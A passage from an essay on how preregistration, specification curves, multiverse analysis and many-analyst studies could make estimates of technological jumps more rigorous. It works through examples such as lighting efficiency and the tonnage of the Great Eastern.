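The specimen leaves out light intensity because anyone who has read about the argon flashes that made it jump by roughly 1,000 years has direct knowledge of that metric. The rule about lamps on general sale would exclude argon flashes anyway, but the researcher should admit to having known about them when writing the rule. Koh and Magee's growth rate of 3.6% a year for lighting efficiency is indirect knowledge, because a long-run average can't be used to tell whether any single lamp was far ahead. It still helps a researcher guess the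 outcome. At that rate, a ten-year jump requires an immediate improvement of about 42%, and a hundred-year jump requires a lamp 34 times as efficient as the last. A researcher who has seen Sood and colleagues' data on light per watt knows more than this and should probably treat efficiency as exploratory.

The promise to report metrics that have no data matters because historians may be quicker to abandon a series that seems to show no jump. Suppose all five candidates pass the check, one jumps, two don't, and two have no usable records. The researcher would report a jump in one of the three measurable metrics, and add that the share of all five that jumped could be from one-fifth to three-fifths.

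AI Impacts didn't follow a formal procedure for choosing its cases. It wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large jumps and in what situations they arise, and it thought a proper frequency would be hard to estimate because good data are rare. A plan like the one above would waste time on unproductive metrics. Researchers would also have to repeat it for many technologies to get a base rate, since a single technology provides almost no evidence about frequency.

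### Does registration change results?

The closest parallel to fixing a metric is in clinical trials, which have a primary outcome, the measure researchers will use to judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All of the later trials had registered their outcomes before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

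Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers could have picked the primary outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have looked successful, not far below the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Registration began for all the trials at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They doubt that tougher comparisons explain the change, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. But in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones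 to favour the drug, perhaps because sponsors registered the trials they expected to go well.

In psychology, whether registration is linked to fewer positive results depends on the type of registration. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary pre-registration, which carries no such promise, by matching 193 registered studies with unregistered ones on related topics. The share of positive results was 69% with registration and 68% without. Registered studies had somewhat smaller effects on average, but the difference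 wasn't statistically significant.

The two studies also counted results differently. Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper and found their standard papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis". Van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, including minor ones that authors had less reason to polish. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 96% and 68% for unregistered work, but not why ordinary registration made no visible difference within the matched pairs. Larger samples in the registered studies could have hidden an effect by making real findings easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size didn't change the result. Researchers who choose to register may also differ from those who don't.

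Economists have found that the content of the registration matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading journals. Authors had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, but only 44 of those registrations included a full analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one.

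| Trials | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered without a full plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with a full plan | 1.38 |

Registration alone made no difference. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that were just significant was about ten percentage points lower in trials with a full plan than in trials that were only registered. But there was no such difference at the 10% threshold, and trials with full plans did not do significantly better on this test than unregistered ones. The difference at 5% may also exist because economists who write full plans are more careful.

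Brodeur and colleagues registered their study after collecting the test results but before coding which trials were registered. They tell readers to treat the study as exploratory because they can't prove they posted the plan before running any analysis. Their plan didn't include the comparison between trials with and without a full plan.

Their distinction between vague and specific registrations applies to technology too. They classed "health outcomes", for example, as vague and "incidence of cardiac arrest" as specific. A plan to study a battery's "energy density" would be vague in the same way.

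Newer studies mostly find fewer positive results among registered studies, but the size of the gap varies greatly. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, which covers research linking brain measures to psychological traits, 21 of 26 registered studies (81%) reported a significant effect, compared with 475 of 489 others (97%). None of the 515 studies used blind analysis. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) found significant results in 16% of registered parapsychology experiments and 46.6% of unregistered ones. Most scientists think psychic effects don't exist, so flexible analysis is a likely reason for the higher figure. But the unregistered experiments all came from journals, which may prefer positive results. *The Uptake of Preregistration* also reports a difference in sports science, but a negligible one.

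### Departures from the plan

Registration may have weak effects partly because researchers don't always follow their registered plans. About a third of the estimates in the registered articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined used outcomes that the registration didn't mention. In sports science, more than two-thirds of the registered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the plan.

Meta-analyses, which combine published results, are the closest of these studies to a survey of past jumps, because the researchers also choose from a record that already exists. Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses*, found that most departures from the plans went undisclosed, with a median of eight. These need not be dishonest. A researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* suggests that people short of time don't bother to report small changes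 they think won't affect the result. A historian could easily fail to report replacing one price series with another for the same reason.

Some departures from a registered plan improve a study. Van den Akker and colleagues realised after registering that their comparison would be fairer without hypotheses that predicted no effect. They removed those hypotheses, told readers, and reported the result with and without them, which hardly differed. The lighting study could handle an unexpectedly bad source the same way.

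Some methodologists doubt that registration is needed, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that statistical inference can be valid without it. Zivot and Andrews, for example, corrected for a search over break dates by calculation alone. To do the same for a search over metrics, a historian first has to list the candidates, preferably before looking at the data.

### What a fixed list would miss

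A new technology often matters because it does something that nobody had asked for. Hardly anyone buying a lamp in 1850 would have cared how many times a second it could switch on and off, but fast switching now lets light-emitting diodes carry data. A list of metrics taken from old books would omit switching speed, and a historian who used only that list might conclude that the diode was just an efficient lamp.

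The historian can measure switching speed anyway and publish the result as exploratory. Weston and colleagues recommend labelling such analyses clearly and leaving out p-values, which readers can't interpret properly without a plan made in advance. Similarly, the historian can report the jump's size in years but leave the metric out of the estimate of how often jumps occur. The historian can still use an exploratory metric to refute a claim that lighting never jumps, and to show what the diode changed. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that researchers can even register exploratory work, by fixing how they will prepare and analyse the data without predicting a result.

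Some evidence suggests that planning research in advance doesn't make it dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 standard papers on similar subjects, and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The ratings were mostly of psychology experiments, so they offer only modest reassurance about studies of the history of invention.

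Exploratory metrics can also join the main list later. Once someone has published figures for the switching speed of lamps, people can track it, and a plan could include it for every lamp invented after that date. The invention that first made people interested in the metric would still never count. This excludes fewer jumps than it seems to, because AI Impacts' method already requires at least two earlier data points before a record can qualify as a jump, and a quality that nobody had measured often has none.

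The resulting frequency would apply only to qualities that people were already tracking. Someone worried about abilities that nobody has thought of yet would want a rate for those too, but it can't be calculated, because historians can count the unexpected qualities that jumped but not all those that might have jumped and didn't.

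## What is learned by running every reasonable measurement?

A registered plan commits researchers to one way of measuring a jump, but another plan might have been just as reasonable and given a different answer. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, make this criticism of pre-registration in general. Readers still see only one combination of choices and can't tell whether the others would have agreed, so one remedy is to run them all.

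### 1,728 ways to count hurricane deaths

A *specification curve* shows the results of all reasonable specifications, sorted by size, with the choices behind each. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced the method four years after the same researchers coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom". The paper demonstrates it on a study which reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find such names less threatening and take fewer precautions. Critics had published four replies to the study, arguing for different ways of analysing the data.

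The first step is to list the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid, and don't duplicate one another. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions: which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a storm's name, which other facts about the storm to adjust for, what type of regression to use, and whether to look for an effect in all storms or mainly in the destructive ones. Combining the options gave 1,728 reasonable specifications.

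The second step is to run them and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which options produced it. The estimates ran from one death fewer to twelve more for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign the theory predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 letters reporting no significant effect and 37 replies reporting one. The marks showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices.

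The third step is to test the curve as a whole. Of the 1,728 results, 1,704 point the same way, but they all come from the same storms. If a few deadly hurricanes happened to have feminine names, nearly every specification will link feminine names to more deaths. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data intact. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500 shuffles, at least 37 specifications were significant, the number found in the real data, so the real result was not unusual (p = 0.85). The agreement in sign wasn't unusual either (p = 0.156).

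The method can also confirm a finding. In one experiment, economists sent employers fictitious job applications, some with distinctively Black names. Those applicants received fewer calls than the others in all 90 specifications that Simonsohn and colleagues ran, and the difference was significant in 85. The shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results (p < 0.002).

### The multiverse

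Steegen and colleagues developed a similar method, *multiverse analysis*, for the choices researchers make in preparing data. They applied it to the menstrual cycle study that Gelman and Loken compared with the one on shirt colours. The study had reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen and colleagues took other ways of preparing the data from the literature, mostly from earlier papers by the group that ran the study, including five definitions of the fertile days. Combining the choices in every consistent way produced 120 versions of the data from the first experiment and 210 from the second.

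In the first experiment, the published effect on religion had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result. In the second, between 42% and 57% of the versions were significant for religion, social attitudes, voting and donations. Much of this variation came from one badly worded question. One possible answer was "dating or involved with only one partner", and a researcher could count women who chose it as single or in a relationship, or leave them out. For social attitudes, nearly every version was significant when these women were counted as single, and none was when they were counted as in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed two-thirds of the versions. Steegen and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on better theories and measurements, which would leave fewer arbitrary choices.

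According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the two methods differ in the type of graph they use and in whether they include a test of the whole set. Steegen and colleagues deliberately do not sum up the evidence in a single number. The graph is easier to apply to technological jumps than the test, and the example of one ship is enough to show what it can reveal.

### Twelve measurements of one ship

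Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because there is no long series for ships of all kinds. It measures size by *tonnage*, an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width, and by *displacement*, the ship's weight. If growth was exponential, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend on tonnage and 407 on displacement. If growth was hyperbolic, meaning that it sped up towards infinity at a definite date, the ship was 11 years ahead on tonnage and 13 on displacement. All four results pass the ten-year threshold, but only the two exponential ones pass a hundred years.

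The tonnage data allow a longer list of specifications. The 416-year figure uses average growth since 1637, when the series begins. A researcher could instead start in 1804, because AI Impacts thinks the trend was a straight line until then and exponential afterwards. The previous record could be the warship *Marlborough*, at 3,853 tons, or the liner *Persia*, at 3,996 tons, both from 1855. Combined with three shapes for the trend, these choices give twelve specifications. The table sorts them by the size of the jump, as a specification curve would.

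| Jump in years | Shape of trend | Trend starts | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | Hyperbola | 1637 | *Persia* |
| 11 | Hyperbola | 1637 | *Marlborough* |
| 14 | Hyperbola | 1804 | *Persia* |
| 17 | Hyperbola | 1804 | *Marlborough* |
| 192 | Exponential | 1804 | *Persia* |
| 214 | Exponential | 1804 | *Marlborough* |
| 392 | Exponential | 1637 | *Persia* |
| 416 | Exponential | 1637 | *Marlborough* |
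| 658 | Straight line | 1804 | *Persia* |
| 735 | Straight line | 1804 | *Marlborough* |
| 1,671 | Straight line | 1637 | *Persia* |
| 1,787 | Straight line | 1637 | *Marlborough* |

The shape of the trend matters most by far. Every hyperbola gives less than 20 years, and every other shape gives more than 190. Starting the trend in 1804 roughly halves the exponential results, while replacing the *Marlborough* with the *Persia* lowers any result by 6 to 16%. The change of ship is enough to push one result below ten years, so not every result meets even the lower threshold.

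### Why the hyperbola gives so little

In AI Impacts' hyperbola, the quantity that falls in a straight line is one divided by the cube of the tonnage T:

1/T³ = a − b × year

The constants a and b come from the earlier ships. If the trend runs from 1637 to the *Marlborough*, 1/T³ reaches zero in about 1869, when T becomes infinite. As Grace points out, a ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about eleven years ahead of the trend. A ship of 8,500 tons would have been ten years ahead. The *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, was 11.25 years ahead, and an infinitely large ship would have been 11.3 years ahead. A ship of any size would have failed the hundred-year test on the hyperbolic trend, so the hyperbolic results are not evidence that the *Great Eastern* was unremarkable.

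There are other reasons to distrust the curve. The same kind of hyperbola, drawn through the records of 1637 and 1765, would have predicted infinitely large ships before 1840. AI Impacts chose the cube because 1/T³ looks fairly straight on a graph. Using 1/T instead would put the ship about 115 years ahead, which counts as large. In the curve's favor, growth was speeding up, whereas an exponential that starts in 1637 averages the fast decades before 1858 with two much slower centuries.

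The curve shapes also disagree much less about 1858 than the table suggests. Extending the trend three years from the last record predicts a ship of 3,900 to 4,400 tons in all twelve specifications, so the *Great Eastern* was 5.3 to 5.9 times as large as predicted. The specifications differ about how long the world would otherwise have waited for a ship that size, because the answer depends on decades that the earlier data don't cover. Reporting both numbers would show readers that the evidence settles how surprising the ship was when it appeared but barely constrains the estimated wait.

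### Lengths, loads and records that stood

The source of a figure can also matter. AI Impacts puts the ship's displacement at 32,160 tons, while EBSCO's *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* gives 22,500. A ship displaces more water when it carries more cargo and coal, so the two figures may describe different loads. Using the lower figure would reduce the exponential jump from 407 years to about 320, but would barely change the hyperbolic jump, which is already close to its maximum.

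Nuño Sempere independently studied the same ship, the *Great Eastern*, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He measures ships by length, using one dataset for passenger ships and another for sailing vessels, which includes the *Great Eastern* because it had sails as well as engines. At 211 metres, it was nearly twice as long as its predecessors. He reports a jump of about 40 years, and the sailing vessel data show a similar result.

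These 40 years don't belong in the table because Sempere counted how long the record stood, from 1858 until the *Oceanic* beat it in 1899, whereas AI Impacts calculates how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach it. The record for internal volume lasted 43 years and the one for passenger capacity 55, by Sempere's count. But a record can last because nobody wants to beat it. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and if that discouraged other shipowners, it made the jump look larger.

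Sempere's data could still provide a comparable result if somebody extended the trend in length before 1858. The *Great Eastern* was 1.74 times as long as the *Persia*. If passenger ships had been growing longer by 0.5% a year, it would be about 108 years ahead of the trend, but at 3% a year it would be only about 16 years ahead. AI Impacts argues that the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper than the Navy's, because the *Persia* was only about 4% larger than the biggest warship. That doesn't rule out a steep trend for passenger ships alone, which may have started much smaller. Even an exponential trend might therefore give a jump of less than a hundred years, so the passenger series is the most useful addition to the list.

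Measuring ships by length instead of tonnage would add little. If ships keep the same proportions, tonnage rises with the cube of length. On an exponential trend, cubing a metric triples both the logarithm of the leap and the yearly growth in logarithms, so the leap still equals the same number of years of past progress. Under the rules for a specification curve, the two metrics are then redundant, and counting both would make the result look better supported than it is.

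The rules can also exclude a specification. Sempere extrapolates the record time for travelling around the world in two ways. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbital flight is one year ahead of the trend if the time itself is extrapolated, and 27.5 years ahead if its logarithm is. Sempere notes that the first method would soon have predicted negative travel times, which is a good reason to exclude it.

### Artificial histories without a jump

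Eight of the twelve specifications put the *Great Eastern* more than a hundred years ahead, but the count alone can't show how unusual that is. They all describe the same ship and, like the hurricane specifications, share most of their data. To test the whole curve, a researcher would have to know what such curves look like when technology progresses smoothly.

Shuffling worked for hurricanes because any storm could have received any name. Shuffling the launch dates of ships would destroy the trend along with the jump. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend *bootstrapping*, which means building artificial data sets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. A version for ships might go as follows:

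1. Fit a smooth trend to each metric.
2. Record how far every ship lay above or below the trend on tonnage, displacement and length.
3. Build an artificial history by adding these departures back to the smooth trends in random order, always keeping the three departures of one ship together.
4. Run every specification on the artificial history and note, for example, the share of results above a hundred years.
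5. Repeat this a thousand times and see how often the artificial share is at least as high as the real one.

Keeping each ship's departures together preserves the correlation between the metrics. If the researcher drew the departures for each metric separately, a ship could be exceptionally heavy but of ordinary length. Large jumps on all three metrics at once would then be much rarer in the artificial histories than in real ones, and the *Great Eastern* would look more significant than it should.

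A harder decision is whether to include the *Great Eastern* among the departures. If it is included, the artificial histories, which are supposed to be smooth, will contain ships more than five times as large as expected, and the real history will seem normal. If it is left out, the largest leap in the naval record before 1858 is the *Duke of Wellington*, which was 21% larger than the last record holder. Matching the *Great Eastern* would take nine or ten such leaps at once. No artificial history would contain anything similar, so the test would only confirm what a graph already shows. A more useful test would draw on many kinds of ships and other large engineering projects to find out how often somebody builds one far bigger than the market needs.

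The simulation also has to copy the way the case was found. Sempere heard about the *Great Eastern* from a Facebook group, and warns that base rates are hard to infer from an example that people brought to him because it was surprising. The simulation should therefore pick the most surprising ship from each artificial history, just as Christiano picked the best of 154 break dates in each artificial history of GNP. If the real search covered many technologies, the simulated search should too.

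### How weak specifications bury an effect

Running more specifications can make the answer worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show this with invented data on 300 people in whom inflammation increases depression, with a true effect of 0.20 in standard units. Four biological markers measure inflammation, one of them badly. In their example, an analyst mechanically combines 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of other variables to adjust for and four rules for outliers, which makes 1,216 specifications.

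The median effect is 0.01, and only 27% of the results are significant. Imperfect markers would weaken any estimate somewhat, but many specifications are also wrong. Half of them adjust for fatigue, which in this invented world is a consequence of both inflammation and depression, and adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the relationship between its causes. These specifications tend to give negative effects, which cancel the positive ones from the better analyses, so someone who trusted the median would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

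Bad options do so much damage because the number of combinations multiplies with each decision. If five decisions have two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one specification in 32 uses the better option throughout. With three options each, only one in 243 does.

Del Giudice and Gangestad describe three ways specifications can fail to be equivalent, and all three occur in the history of technology. One source may be less accurate than another, as with the two high claims for Whitney's first cotton gin. One analysis may be less precise than another because it uses 32 book prices rather than hundreds. Two analyses may also measure different effects, such as energy per kilogram and energy per dollar.

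Pooling measures of power per kilogram with measures of power per dollar would be a serious mistake. Suppose a historian lists twelve versions of the atomic bomb's power per kilogram, all showing a large jump, and eleven versions of its power per dollar, none showing one. The median specification shows a large jump. If the historian drops two of the per-kilogram versions as redundant, the median shows none. The median changes even though the bomb hasn't, and it doesn't measure anything an air force wanted from a weapon.

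The twelve measurements of the *Great Eastern* all concern tonnage, but their median also depends heavily on which ones are included. The median of the full list is about 300 years. It falls to about 105 years without the straight lines, which a critic could reasonably drop because AI Impacts considers the trend after 1804 exponential. It rises to about 540 years without the hyperbolas, which another critic could reasonably drop because they predict infinitely large ships by a finite date. The full table is more informative than any of these medians because it shows that the answer depends on the shape of the trend.

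### One curve for each question

The obvious reply is to draw a separate curve for each question. Del Giudice and Gangestad do this with their invented data. They keep only the specifications they can defend, and because they aren't sure whether fatigue is a cause or a consequence of depression, they analyse the two possibilities separately. This leaves two sets of six specifications instead of the original 1,216.

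For the atomic bomb, a historian could plot one curve for explosive power per kilogram. Varying the weight, the measure of damage and the shape of the trend would change the size of the jump, but nearly all the results would probably be thousands of years of earlier progress or more. A second curve, for power per dollar, would have hardly any points, since nobody has a series of earlier prices. With separate curves, readers could see that the jump per kilogram is secure and the jump per dollar is unknown, which a pooled curve would hide. Epoch AI similarly reported each metric separately when it looked for an acceleration in AI, so readers could see that WeirdML didn't follow the other three.

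Separate curves bring back part of the original problem, because a historian can publish the one with the jump and leave out the others. The list of questions therefore has to be public too, preferably before anyone calculates the results. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering a whole specification curve in advance. The lighting plan, for example, could specify windows of 20, 30 and 50 years and both linear and exponential trends, giving six results for each metric.

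A more basic objection is that someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this, and add that removing all judgement would be neither possible nor desirable, but they argue that a list of 1,728 specifications is harder to rig unnoticed than a list of one. They also think a curve helps to sort disagreements. If two researchers accept the same specifications but reported different ones, the curve resolves their dispute. If they reject each other's specifications, they need to argue about theory rather than run more calculations.

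*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, describes one such argument, about teenagers and digital technology. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve on three large surveys and concluded that the link between technology use and well-being was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own specification curve on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being. The results differ partly because the second analysis asked a narrower question, about social media and girls rather than all digital technology and all teenagers. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise Orben and Przybylski for including more than 15,000 shortened versions of the questionnaires, some with only a single item. They estimate the reliability of one item from a 25-item questionnaire at about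 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire.

Rohrer and colleagues warn that readers of these displays tend to treat the share of specifications that give a result as the probability that the result is true. By that reasoning, there would be a two-thirds chance that the *Great Eastern* was a large jump, because it counts as one under eight of the twelve specifications. But the researcher decided how many hyperbolas to include, and could have lowered the share to half by adding four more. A safer reading is that any result from a specification we accept is possible, but this works only if every specification on the list is justified.

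### Many analysts, one set of data

One person's list will reflect that person's habits, so another approach is to let independent teams choose. In the best-known attempt, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

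Rohrer and colleagues report that a later reanalysis by Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl greatly reduced the disagreement among the teams by keeping only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question. "Are referees more likely to punish darker-skinned players?" could mean that such players receive more cards overall, or that they receive more than other players who commit the same fouls. Adjusting for a player's position on the field brings an analysis closer to the second question.

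The same dispute returned in 2025 on a much larger scale. Matthias Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas ran huge numbers of models on questions in political science and found that the results varied widely. Auspurg replied that once a researcher chooses the exact quantity to estimate, many of the models are no longer justified, and that those models had produced much of the variation. The reply's title recommends "a few thoughtful models" over "billions of regressions".

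If the aim is to learn how researchers behave, though, the different interpretations are themselves a finding. Rohrer and colleagues point out that scientists often state their theories too vaguely to determine the exact question, which makes the choice of question another researcher degree of freedom. The question "Did the *Great Eastern* represent a jump in ship size?" is vague in this way.

AI Impacts and Sempere amount to a tiny study of this kind, because AI Impacts learned of Sempere's work only after finishing its own. They differed on which ships to compare and whether to measure length or capacity, but most of all on how they defined a year of jump. Sempere found a jump of 40 years and AI Impacts found one of 400, and nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the ships and how much from the definition. If both had first agreed to extrapolate the pre-1858 trend, the remaining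 differences would have shown how much the result depends on the data.
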